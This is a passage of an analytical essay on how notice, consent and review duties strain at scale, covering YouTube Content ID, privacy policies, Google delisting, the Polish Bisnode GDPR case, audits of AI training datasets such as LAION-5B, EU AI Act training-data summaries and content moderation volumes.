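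An uploader who objects must first send his dispute to the claimant. He might argue that the system has misidentified the music, that he has a licence or that his use is fair. The claimant has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or request a removal; otherwise the claim expires. If the claimant upholds it, the uploader can appeal. To maintain the claim after an appeal, the claimant must file a formal removal request, which brings the dispute back under section 512. A mistaken uploader then risks a copyright strike, a penalty that can eventually lead to the loss of his channel.

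ASCAP had to prove to a judge that its fees were reasonable, but in Content ID the claimant makes the first decision on its own claim. Very few disputes reach an outsider. In 2025, YouTube reinstated videos in 10,698 cases after the uploader persisted with the dispute, leaving the claimant to go to court if it still objected. Fewer than 1 per cent of these cases led to a lawsuit.

### Do few disputes mean few errors?

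When YouTube published its first figures in 2021, it emphasised in *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* that uploaders rarely raised disputes, especially where detection was automatic. EFF, the digital rights group whose lawyers had represented Lenz, was unconvinced. It argued that creators lack the time and money to lobby YouTube and cannot easily leave because it has no real rival.

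In 2025 uploaders disputed 12.8 million of the 2.5 billion claims, or 0.51 per cent. They won 67 per cent of these disputes, and 75 per cent of the appeals they made after a claimant rejected a dispute. Uploaders therefore won about 8.7 million disputes that year, although some may have won only because the claimant let the deadline pass.

Those victories, if counted as errors, come to about 0.35 per cent of all claims. That would be the full error rate only if uploaders successfully contested every mistaken claim. If they successfully contested one in twenty, the true rate would be about 7 per cent, and YouTube's published figures would be the same.

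Uploaders often have little reason to dispute a Content ID claim. It usually leaves the video up and diverts its advertising revenue, so an uploader who was earning none loses nothing. A removal through the web form takes the video down, and uploaders contested 9.9 per cent of those in 2025, about nineteen times the rate for Content ID. Web-form requests are also less reliable, which explains part of the difference. YouTube judged more than 6 per cent of them to be probable false claims of ownership.

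An outside test can measure errors without depending on anyone to complain. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode and recorded which ones Content ID flagged. The system flagged 45 per cent of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45 per cent of those it should have caught. The researchers blamed YouTube's access rules more than its matching technology. They attributed the wrongful claims to "copyright trolls", who claim rights they do not have, and found that the system protected major record labels better than independent ones.

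These rates apply to videos that the researchers selected, so they do not mean that 45 per cent of the 2.5 billion claims are wrong. They do show that mistakes can be common for some kinds of material while the overall dispute rate stays below 1 per cent. A single bad reference file can also affect thousands of videos, as YouTube acknowledges in TorrentFreak's *Fewer Rightsholders Use YouTube Content ID But They Flag More Content* (2022).

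### A notice to a model

Even a notice that no human reads has to identify some material and where to find it. In copyright research described in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024), Cooper and co-authors trace a work through the generative AI "supply chain", from its creation through datasets and training to a model's output. They argue that it is unclear what a takedown notice would refer to in a generative model.

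A notice could target several points along this chain. The copy in a training dataset may have an address, but a trained model has no separate entry for the work, just as it has none for a person's data. A website that hosts other people's models could delete the whole model file, but that would also remove everything else the model can do. An infringing picture the model produces may exist only on one user's screen, and the next user's request may produce it again.

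Section 512 also suits AI developers poorly. It protects hosts for material stored "at the direction of a user", but developers usually choose their own training data. They therefore have less to gain from answering notices than a blog host does.

Ghosal and colleagues later tested separate sets of neurons that would let a notice refer to something inside the model. This would help little with the most valuable characters and songs, because they appear in thousands of sources.

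A developer could instead imitate Content ID by comparing each output with a library of reference files before showing it. This would catch close copies, but a new drawing of Spider-Man might match no file in the library. The filter might also block a lawful parody, and the user who asked for it could not send a counter-notice, because section 512 allows one only when a host has removed stored material.

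## Privacy notice and consent stop working, 2008 to 2019

Copyright owners could hire firms to send their notices, but privacy law left most of the work to individuals, who had to find out what each company planned to do with their data and then decide whether to accept it. In the United States, notice and consent began as a voluntary practice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business conduct, wrote in 1998 that a company could easily give notice by posting a page on its website, and that visitors could choose by clicking a box. It then took action against companies that broke their posted promises, though most companies did not have to promise anything in particular. A visitor who kept using the site and did not opt out counted as having agreed.

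### Forty minutes a day

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated how long a person would need to read the privacy policy of every site she visited, once a year. They found that the policies of 75 popular websites ranged from 144 to 7,669 words, with a median of 2,514. At 250 words a minute, a typical speed for someone with a high school education, the median policy takes ten minutes to read.

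McDonald and Cranor had to estimate how many sites a person visited in a year, because the ratings company Nielsen had no annual figure. Nielsen reported that in March 2008 American internet users visited an average of 66 different sites at work and 119 at home. McDonald and Cranor counted 14 of these as visited in both places, which left 171 a month. They then used the overlap between weeks to estimate the annual number. Home users visited 40 sites a week but only 119 a month, or 74 per cent of the 160 they would have visited if every week's sites had been new. The figure for work was 66 per cent. McDonald and Cranor applied these percentages to twelve months and got 1,462 sites a year. At ten minutes for each site's privacy policy, reading them all would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online.

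McDonald and Cranor estimated that even skimming privacy policies would take 154 hours a year. They timed 212 volunteers searching a policy for answers to simple questions, and discarded 44 outlying results. They based the annual estimate on the roughly six minutes it took to find the company's street address.

The number of sites is the weakest part of McDonald and Cranor's estimate of reading time. Nielsen's average for all users, wherever they browsed, was only 105 sites a month, which would reduce the time to about 150 hours a year. Someone who visited the same 171 sites every month would need about 29 hours. But the estimate leaves out time spent comparing policies before choosing a site, although the FTC was counting on such comparisons to make companies compete on privacy. McDonald and Cranor thought comparing policies might double the time. Even 29 hours is more than the 26 hours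 that the average American taxpayer spent on federal income tax in 2000.

They also estimated that this time was worth $781 billion a year for the whole country, compared with about $21 billion spent on online advertising. Most of the $781 billion is working time, which they valued at twice the average wage, so the comparison is less reliable than the estimate of hours.

Policies have since become longer. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) cites an analysis of the twenty most-used apps of 2018, whose policies averaged 3,964 words. Google's policy took two minutes to read in 1999 and thirty in 2018.

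### What a refusal cannot stop

Solove had already argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2012) that faster reading would not solve the problem. He used "privacy self-management" for laws that give people rights and leave them to weigh the costs and benefits of sharing their data. People deal with too many organisations to do this for each one. Harm also often comes from combining data that different organisations collected over several years. A shopping record, a fitness app and a location history may together point to an illness that none of them would suggest alone. A person deciding about the fitness app can't know what data the others hold or who will eventually combine it.

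Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, argued that even a well-informed refusal may not protect the person who makes it. Their example was the American retailer Target, which wanted to identify pregnant customers. Analysts studied the purchases of the small number who had joined its baby shower registry, then looked for similar purchases in other customers' records. A customer who had kept her pregnancy private could get a high pregnancy score because other women had disclosed theirs. Barocas and Nissenbaum called this "the tyranny of the minority". Once the people who agree are a fairly representative sample of the population, a company loses little when anyone else refuses.

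This kind of inference gives only probabilities, and it needs some data about the person who refused. Target could score the pregnant customer because it had a record of her purchases. If she had paid cash and not used a loyalty card, Target could not have inferred anything about her from the registry. But she would have had to hide ordinary purchases that few people consider sensitive, and no notice could have listed in advance which ones mattered.

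Barocas and Nissenbaum wanted to keep consent. They pointed out that in medicine, patients give consent after doctors and review boards have judged the risks acceptable. In privacy law, consent was often the only check, and it made almost any use of the data permissible.

### The case for keeping consent

Solove calls most privacy consent fictitious but makes a strong argument for keeping it. If individuals do not decide, the government has to specify in advance which uses of data to allow. Some people are glad to exchange data for discounts or free services, or to let an app follow their location because it is useful. They may be choosing badly, but the law lets people make bad choices in most areas of life. If the state overrode every poorly informed privacy decision, people would have very few left to make.

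He proposes letting people consent but limiting what their consent permits. A company would have to obtain a customer's click appropriately. It would still owe her a duty of loyalty, and could not defeat her reasonable expectations or expose her to unreasonable risk. A regulator could then ask what the company did with the data, which is easier to investigate than what the customer understood when she clicked.

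Notice may be worth keeping even without consent. Susser (2019) argues in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* that if the problem with notice and consent is that it gives people too little control, removing a partial means of control makes no sense. Published policies also help regulators. The FTC could bring its cases about broken promises only because companies had put those promises in writing.

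### One refusal for every website

Software might have reduced the number of privacy decisions users had to make. P3P, an early standard, let a site describe its privacy policy in code so that a browser could compare it with the user's preferences. Popular browsers supported it, but McDonald and Cranor noted that most users remained unfamiliar with it. Do Not Track was simpler. A user ticked one box, and her browser added a message to every request it sent, asking the recipient not to track her. The FTC's staff backed the idea in 2010, and the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes technical standards for the web, formed a group in 2011 to define what the message meant.

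Do Not Track was a signal that a browser sent to ask websites not to track its user. It worked only if companies chose to obey it, and they couldn't agree on whether that meant collecting no data or only not using the data to choose advertisements. In 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers objected that a default did not express the user's choice, and their trade alliance told members that they did not have to honour a signal sent that way. The objection was reasonable, but the industry itself treated a user's silence as permission to track her.

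California passed a law in 2013 requiring sites to disclose how they responded to the Do Not Track signal. A site could comply by stating in its privacy policy, which hardly anyone read, that it ignored the signal. The World Wide Web Consortium closed its working group on the signal in January 2019, after failing to win enough support from browser makers and advertisers. Solove cites the observation that neither the United States nor the European Union ever made the signal legally binding.

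He doubts that software can make good decisions about sharing data, because the right answer depends on the circumstances, but he accepts that a blanket refusal is easy to automate. Do Not Track automated refusal well, but it failed because companies lost nothing by ignoring it. California's regulations have since required businesses to treat a newer signal, Global Privacy Control, as a valid request to opt out of the sale of personal data.

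Bundling consent can also work against the user. American law once required a person's consent each time a company disclosed a video she had watched. Netflix, which wanted customers to share their viewing on social media, persuaded Congress to allow a single consent to cover all such disclosures for two years. A customer who agreed might not think of a film she would rather keep private.

### Google reviews links one by one

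In 2014 Europe's highest court gave Google, which had a huge number of users, a new duty to review individual requests. The case began when a search for Mario Costeja González's name turned up an old newspaper advertisement for the auction of his property over social security debts. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-131/12, Google Spain*, he first asked the newspaper to stop showing the information, without success.

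In its *Judgment in Case C-131/12* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a search engine operator is responsible for its own processing of personal data on other people's pages. A person can ask the operator to remove a link from the results for his name, and can complain to the authorities if it refuses. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, his privacy normally outweighs both the operator's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information by searching his name. The public's interest may prevail if, for example, he plays a role in public life. The original page stays online, and searches unrelated to his name can still find it.

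According to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, the company had received 1,728,375 requests covering 6,809,234 links by 16 February 2025. It had decided on about 5.9 million of the links and removed 51.3 per cent of those. The other links were awaiting a decision or more information. The removal rate has risen from the 43.4 per cent that Fortune (2018) reported seven years earlier, though the mix of requests may also have changed.

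Google says it reviews each request manually and briefly explains any refusal. It removed a 2003 article about a Croatian family's living conditions because the public had little interest in it. It refused to remove any of 11 links about a Bulgarian politician, citing the politician's current public role. The links included information about the politician's sexual orientation, which the politician had already disclosed in a book.

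People submitted about 814,000 links to Google in 2024, according to its running totals. Assuming, for illustration, that each took ten minutes to review, the work would take about 136,000 hours, or 68 people working full time for a year. Google can easily afford that. It receives several thousand times as many copyright requests, so software handles most of those.

A person whose removal request Google refuses can appeal, but readers who can no longer find a removed page cannot, and the judgment gave the page's publisher no part in the decision. Google releases totals and anonymised examples, but outsiders cannot use them to check whether a particular removal was right. The system therefore protects better against wrongful refusals than against wrongful removals.

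### The GDPR keeps individual duties

The GDPR, which began to apply in May 2018, kept individual notice and consent but made consent harder to obtain. A person must take an active step to agree and be able to agree to each purpose separately. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, acknowledged that people who face many consent requests every day stop reading them, but it left organisations to find a solution. Solove's description of cookie banners, the pop-up requests that people click away to reach a page, suggests that few have found one.

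Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Companies often rely instead on "legitimate interest", which lets them proceed without asking if the person's interests do not outweigh theirs, though the person may object later. The regulation also gave organisations duties that cover their operations as a whole. They must keep records, assess high-risk projects in advance and be able to prove that they comply, and some must appoint a data protection officer. One risk assessment can cover a project that affects ten million customers, and a regulator can examine it.

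Individual notice survived too, but Article 14(5)(b) excuses an organisation that did not get the data from the people themselves if telling them "proves impossible or would involve a disproportionate effort". The clause applies in particular to archiving, research and statistics. Recital 62, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, lists the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards as factors to consider. In their guidelines, European regulators tell organisations to weigh the effort of informing people against the effect on them of not knowing. AI developers that train on scraped data now rely on this exemption.

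The test gives no figure for how much effort is too much, and a large number of people is not enough by itself to qualify an organisation for the exemption. The organisation may have a stronger case when the data is old, because addresses go out of date and the information matters less. Publishing the information does not qualify an organisation for the exemption, because any organisation that qualifies has to publish it anyway.

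### Six and a half million missing letters

Poland's data protection authority, UODO, applied this test to Bisnode, a company that sold business reports. Bisnode had gathered names, addresses and other details from public registers. Its database held about 7.6 million records on individuals, many of whom ran or had run one-person businesses. It emailed a privacy notice to those whose email addresses it had and relied on a notice on its website for everyone else.

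In *Decision ZSPR.421.3.2018* (2019), the Polish regulator UODO found that Bisnode had not informed 6,671,368 people. The company had only mobile numbers for 181,142 of them and only postal addresses for the other 6,490,226. Bisnode argued that the data was public and the risk to people low. It put the cost of registered letters at more than 33.7 million zlotys, which works out to 5.20 zlotys a letter, against revenue of 34.8 million in 2018. It said the burden might force it to leave Poland, and pointed out that in 2016 UODO's predecessor had accepted a website notice in a similar case.

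UODO replied that the law did not require registered post, only some way for the company to prove that it had informed people. UODO also held that writing to an address already in the database, or phoning a number, was neither impossible nor disproportionate. According to Bird & Bird's *A million PLN fine for GDPR*, the regulator thought that a data broker should include the cost of notice in its business model. It ordered Bisnode to inform the business owners within three months and fined it 943,470 zlotys, about 221,000 euros.

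The company did not have to track down shareholders and board members whose contact details were missing from the registers, because UODO accepted that searching elsewhere could take disproportionate effort.

| People in the database | How Bisnode could reach them | UODO in 2019 | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 682,439 | Email | Bisnode had informed them | No dispute |
| 181,142 | Mobile phone only | Inform them | Upheld for active and suspended businesses |
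| 6,490,226, of whom 2,924,443 had no active business | Post only | Inform them | Upheld for active and suspended businesses, annulled for closed ones |
| Shareholders and board members without contact details | A search in other sources | No individual notice needed | No dispute |

The fine came to about 0.14 zlotys for each uninformed person, while a registered letter cost 5.20 zlotys. The order to inform people was therefore much more expensive than the fine. Even at half the price, the letters would have cost nearly half a year's revenue.

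In GDPR Report, Ali Talip Pınarbaşı criticised UODO for not doing the balancing that the exemption calls for. He argued that a company can almost always send letters if it is willing to go bankrupt, so being able to send them cannot show that the effort is proportionate. In his view, a regulator should compare the cost with the actual harm to people, which may be small where a company uses strong safeguards. UODO did rely heavily on Bisnode having the addresses, and Pınarbaşı is right that this cannot settle the question.

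IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that more than 12,000 of the roughly 682,000 people Bisnode informed objected to its use of their data, or about 1.8 per cent. If the people without email addresses had objected at the same rate, there would have been about 115,000 more objections. The number might have been lower, because replying to an email is easier than answering a letter, but most of them had no realistic chance to object through a notice on the website of a company they had never dealt with.

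In December 2019 an administrative court in Warsaw upheld the duty to inform people with active or suspended businesses. It annulled the order to inform people whose businesses had closed, because UODO had not established whether letters to the old addresses would reach anyone. It also annulled the fine, whose size depended partly on the number of people affected, and told UODO to reconsider both.

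Bisnode appealed against the part it had lost and wanted the EU's top court to decide whether the cost of several million letters could count as disproportionate if it threatened a company's solvency. In *III OSK 2538/21* (2023), the Naczelny Sąd Administracyjny, Poland's Supreme Administrative Court, dismissed the appeal without referring the question. It held that courts should interpret the exemption narrowly and apply it mainly to public purposes such as research, statistics and archives. UODO, which announced the result in *The Supreme Administrative Court upheld the decision of the Personal Data Protection Office* (2023), still had to reconsider the fine and the order on closed businesses.

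The Polish ruling resembles the American one in Kenneth Mullane's case, which required a bank to write to the beneficiaries whose addresses it had and allowed newspaper notice for those it could not trace. But the American court accepted that some letters would not arrive, since any beneficiary who objected would protect all the others. A Polish trader who objects protects only himself, so each missing letter matters more. Notice would also have cost Bisnode far more in proportion to its business than it cost the bank, which makes the case closer to Morton Eisen's, with its two and a quarter million letters. Unlike Eisen, who had to pay to notify people he was trying to help, Bisnode would have paid to notify people whose data it sold.

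The two legal systems also treat a missing address differently. In Mullane's case, the bank did not have to write to people whose addresses it didn't know. The Warsaw court noted that the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Because Bisnode said it had no current addresses for the former traders, the court told UODO to examine whether the company's use of their data was lawful at all.

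## Training datasets too large to inspect, 2016 to 2026

Bisnode had the name of everyone in its database, but in the same years AI researchers were using software to gather datasets that no person had looked through, so nobody knew what they contained.

### From labelled pictures to scraped ones

Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced ImageNet in 2009. They gathered candidate pictures from search engines, and tens of thousands of online workers voted on whether each one matched its label. The collection grew to about 14 million images.

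In 2016 Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of some ten million pictures of about 100,000 people, which software had collected from the web. Microsoft had not asked the people pictured, and it withdrew the dataset in 2019. In 2020 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures scraped from the web, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported racist and misogynistic labels in it. Its creators explained that even checking by hand could not guarantee that every offensive picture would be removed, because there were so many pictures and they were so small.

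LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022, was about seventy times larger. LAION took image addresses from Common Crawl's archive and used each picture's alt text instead of a label written by a worker. It relied on CLIP to check the pairs. CLIP is an OpenAI model that turns a picture and a sentence into two lists of numbers, which are similar when the sentence fits the picture. LAION discarded pairs whose similarity fell below a set threshold, about nine-tenths of some 50 billion candidates.

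CLIP tested only whether a caption matched its picture. A photograph of a passport captioned "my passport" passes easily, and so does an insulting caption that describes its picture accurately. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs that it never published, so what was included in this dataset depended partly on another dataset that outsiders could not inspect.

Schuhmann and colleagues scored the pairs for watermarks, sexual content and toxic language, and let people who downloaded the dataset decide what to exclude. They also published a page where anyone could search for pictures. This openness made the audits possible and helped the photographer Robert Kneschke, who found his own work in LAION's data and sued.

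### What the audits found

In 2021 Birhane, Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe typed ordinary words into the search page for LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. In *Multimodal datasets: misogyny, pornography, and malignant stereotypes* they reported finding images of rape, pornography and racist slurs, some of which came up for harmless words describing women. A search like this proves that the material is there but gives little indication of how common it is.

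In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane and other colleagues ran captions from LAION-400M and from the two-billion-pair English part of LAION-5B through a program that detects hateful, targeted or aggressive text. The proportion of hateful captions was nearly 12 per cent higher in the larger dataset. The program makes mistakes, but they matter less when it judges both datasets in the same way. Removing pairs whose images scored as unsafe left some hateful captions behind, because a harmless image can have a hateful caption.

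Researchers needed a different method to find child sexual abuse material, because possessing it is a crime and they could not download the pictures and look. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, relied mainly on hashes, short codes that software computes from an image file. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes for images they have identified. A cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy, while a perceptual hash still matches after someone has resized or recompressed the picture. Thiel also searched for images similar to the ones he had matched and used a classifier to find abuse images that had not yet been identified.

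He counted 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, which Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported as "over 1,000". The observatory's announcement, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, reported hundreds of images already known to such organisations. All these numbers are minimums, because hash lists cover only images that someone has already reported and many of the dataset's links no longer worked by 2023.

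The confirmed entries amount to about one in 5.8 million. A random sample of 100,000 would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of including any, so a curator could have sampled carefully and found none. Even so, Axios noted that a small number of abuse images may be enough for a model to produce many more synthetic ones.

LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. It had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations in Britain and Canada, more than twice the number Thiel had confirmed. LAION could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded, or the models they had trained on them.

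These findings describe particular datasets between 2021 and 2024 and may not apply to Re-LAION-5B or to what developers use today. Hong and colleagues' later audit of CommonPool showed that the problem was not limited to LAION. Outsiders cannot repeat these audits on the training data of the leading commercial models because the developers do not publish it.

### Documentation debt

Bender, Gebru and colleagues had warned of this in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper about large language models. They wrote that a developer has "documentation debt" when its dataset lacks adequate records and is too large to document afterwards. The debt grows with every new model built on the data, since each inherits the gaps. They recommended that projects budget for documentation as part of the cost of collection and collect no more data than they can document.

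What this rule would permit depends on what counts as documentation. If a person has to look at every picture, the rule would exclude anything near the size of LAION-5B. If it is enough to record where each item came from, when, under what terms and which filters it passed, a crawler can record most of that as it collects the items. Bender and colleagues also asked curators to explain why they had chosen their sources and whose views those sources represented, but a curator can answer that for a group of websites without reading each page.

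Some developers argue that filters and sampling suffice, which is reasonable for most defects. A model can learn to recognise chairs from a dataset with some mislabelled chairs, and a sample gives a good estimate of how many labels are wrong. Software can also compare billions of entries with a list of known illegal images, which no team of people could do, and this was done for Re-LAION-5B. These methods are weaker where a single item matters, such as a medical record, or where no list of what to look for exists.

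Few developers publish how often their filters fail, and outside tests like the one Hong and colleagues ran on CommonPool's face detector are rare. When unacceptable items are rare, even an accurate filter can discard mostly acceptable ones. Suppose that one picture in a thousand in a dataset the size of LAION-5B is unacceptable, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would miss about 290,000 bad pictures and discard 58 million good ones, and more than nine in ten of its discards would be mistakes. A stricter setting would miss fewer bad pictures but discard more good ones, so a developer who wants more data has a reason to choose a looser one.

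### A form with a list of websites

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Under the Act, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise their rights. The Act does not limit how much data developers may collect.

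The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form for this summary. The form covers every stage of training and applies to free and open-source models too. A provider ticks a size band for each type of material, describes its sources, and explains how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. The Commission did not ask for the proportions of the training mix or a list of individual works, citing trade secrets as one reason.

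The template requires providers to list the top 10 per cent of domains their own crawlers collected from, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* had argued for a similar requirement because web-scale crawls are difficult to document systematically but the biggest sites can be listed. According to MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, the rule's scope confused some of those who had to apply it.

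Suppose a developer crawls a million sites, including one that holds a photographer's portfolio. The developer has to list 100,000 domains, or 1,000 if it is a small company. Because a few sites hold a large share of the web's content, the list may cover most of what the developer took but leave out most of the site owners. The photographer's site is probably too small to be listed.

| Where the material came from | What the provider must publish | What the photographer can learn |
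|---|---|---|
| Its own crawlers | Crawler names, dates, kinds of site, top 10% of domains | Whether her site was among the largest sources |
| Public datasets | The name of each one that exceeds 3% of the public data of its type | Which datasets to search for her site |
| Licensed collections | Yes or no, and the type of material | Nothing about any particular deal |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Usually nothing about her own pictures |
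| Users of its products | Which products | Whether pictures she uploaded there may be included |

The domain list excludes sites that the provider reached through a ready-made archive such as Common Crawl, which counts as a public dataset. If her domain is missing, the provider may never have visited it, may have taken too little from it, or may have got it from an archive. If the list includes a large photo-sharing site where she posts her work, she still doesn't know whether the provider took her pictures.

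The summary lists the names of the provider's crawlers, so a rightholder can ask for her site to be left out of future crawls, and it includes whether the provider says it obeys such requests. For sites not on the list, the Commission recommends that providers tell rightholders on request whether they used them, but answering is voluntary. The summary does not replace the privacy notices that the GDPR requires.

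The rules allow documentation debt as an excuse. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish, and they may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately burdensome to retrieve, as long as they state and justify those gaps. A developer that kept poor records therefore has less to disclose than one that kept good records.

### What the summaries contain

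The duty began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission's AI Office could enforce it. That December, in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Warso and Keller quoted in full what OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published about the data behind their latest models, which was a short paragraph from each company.

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for such summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded the five documents on 242 questions, giving more weight to the important questions and marking each answer sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency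 and 97 per cent for usefulness. Microsoft's document got 33 and 25 per cent. In response to the template's question about whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

By the autumn the number had grown to 80, according to *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The lab also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. It called that analysis preliminary, and the template lets one summary cover several models. Small developers that publish their work openly, such as Pleias in France, got most of the top grades. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+.

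A low grade does not prove a breach, because the researchers counted the template's optional fields as compulsory. Models that use few sources are also easier to describe. Apertus had no crawler of its own, and Bria, which scored well, trained only on licensed images, for which the template requires very little detail. The grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, and the researchers lack access to the data they would need to check the answers.

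The domain list is compulsory, though, and the largest developers have left it out. When enforcement began in August, the group reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. A month later, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) listed the most relevant domains as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", along with legal resources, document-sharing services and community sites. A rightholder cannot look up her own website in a list of categories.

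OpenAI named Common Crawl as its only large public dataset but did not identify which releases it used. Common Crawl publishes a new release about every month, each with a searchable index, so the release dates would have let the photographer check whether the archive had fetched her site. OpenAI said its own crawling ran from March 2013 to May 2026. That period starts more than two years before the company existed, and OpenAI did not explain who did the early crawling. It wrote that its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers, but gave no error rates.

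The size bands also provide little information. Six of the 11 filings compared in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* are in the top band for text, more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These six include filings for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and an open model from Hugging Face with only three billion parameters.

A California law, AB 2013, also requires developers to describe their training data, and they have given similar answers. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, points out that Anthropic described its datasets as comprising "billions of tokens", although Meta had used 15 trillion tokens for a single model in 2024. xAI has sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech.

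The European rules carry stronger penalties, up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened a channel for complaints. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, says the Office is investigating the training summaries in particular. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

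Even with full enforcement, the photographer would not find out whether a model was trained on her pictures. The Commission has said that the Office will check whether providers filled in the template correctly, but not whether they used any particular work.

### Public enough to scrape, private enough to keep secret

According to Solow-Niederman's *AI and Doctrinal Collapse* (2026), OpenAI has argued that its training data is public and therefore free of copyright and privacy restrictions, yet has refused to disclose that data, calling it proprietary and confidential. Her wider argument about American law starts from this apparent inconsistency.

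Solow-Niederman attributes this to the overlap of two bodies of law with different purposes. Copyright gives authors an incentive to create by letting them own and sell what they make. American privacy law gives people control over their information, but tends to assume that they gave up that control once they made something public. When both govern the same data and the boundary between them blurs, a company with good lawyers can choose whichever set of ideas suits the dispute. In *The New York Times*'s copyright case, for instance, the newspaper wanted OpenAI to preserve its chatbot's output, and OpenAI objected that this would violate its users' privacy. Solow-Niederman accepts that blurred boundaries can be useful, but objects that this one mainly helps established companies, which can buy data from other businesses or get broad consent from users through their terms of service.

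OpenAI could answer that the two claims are about different things, since every page may be public while the selection is secret. Choosing which sites to use, in what proportions and after what filtering costs a developer money, and a competitor would gain by copying those choices. American trade secret law protects combinations of public elements. A lawyer can therefore take both positions without contradiction, and without necessarily confusing privacy with copyright.

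This is a good argument for keeping the recipe secret, but in the European template developers list the sites that supplied the most material, not the recipe. Warso and Keller expect these lists to be nearly identical, because they think the main developers all train on more or less everything publicly available. If so, publishing the lists would reveal no useful secret. Warso and Keller also concede that the lists might not help individuals find their own data.

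Developers can also argue that fuller disclosure is impossible, and for individual works they have support from outside the industry in EFF, which opposed a Californian bill that would make developers list the registered copyrighted works they use. According to an article on Techdirt's *ai training* page, EFF objected that the U.S. Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to compare with, that many works online lack reliable ownership information, and that only the largest companies could attempt the task. These objections don't apply to listing domain names, because a crawler needs the address of every page it fetches, and a program can count how much it took from each site.

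A photographer can still sue over her pictures. A court may then order the developer to open its records, but she first needs some reason to believe that her work is in them.

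## Content moderation moves from single decisions to whole systems, 2018 to 2026

Content moderation means removing, hiding or demoting posts that break the law or a platform's own rules, and suspending accounts. Someone whose post vanishes from a social network usually notices, whereas a photographer may never find out that a developer trained a model on her pictures. People affected by moderation want to know why it happened, and they want somebody to review the decision. Explanation and review are both duties to individuals, and a platform with billions of posts can argue that its scale makes them infeasible.

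### Too many videos to watch

In 2018 Facebook's reviewers looked at about two million items a day, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that they were wrong more than 10% of the time on some kinds of content. Human review was also too slow. When a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video within a day, and software blocked 1.2 million of those during upload.

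When YouTube sent reviewers home in spring 2020 because of the pandemic, it let its software remove more videos without human review first. It took down 11.4 million videos between April and June, nearly twice as many as in the previous quarter. Appeals roughly doubled to 325,000, and the share that succeeded rose from a quarter to half. YouTube had knowingly accepted more wrongful removals to leave fewer harmful videos up.

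Moderation on TikTok is now largely automated. The company reported removing about 189 million videos between April and June 2025, about 0.7 per cent of everything uploaded. Software made about 87 per cent of those removals, and TikTok later restored 7.4 million videos.

These numbers imply about 27 billion uploads in three months. Having a person watch each one for thirty seconds would take about 225 million hours, or 450,000 people working full time. Watching only the videos that TikTok removed would take about 3,200 people, which a company of that size could afford. Human review of every upload is therefore infeasible, but a second review of each removal is possible, though expensive, and a second review of each appeal would cost less.

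### Judging the system or the mistake

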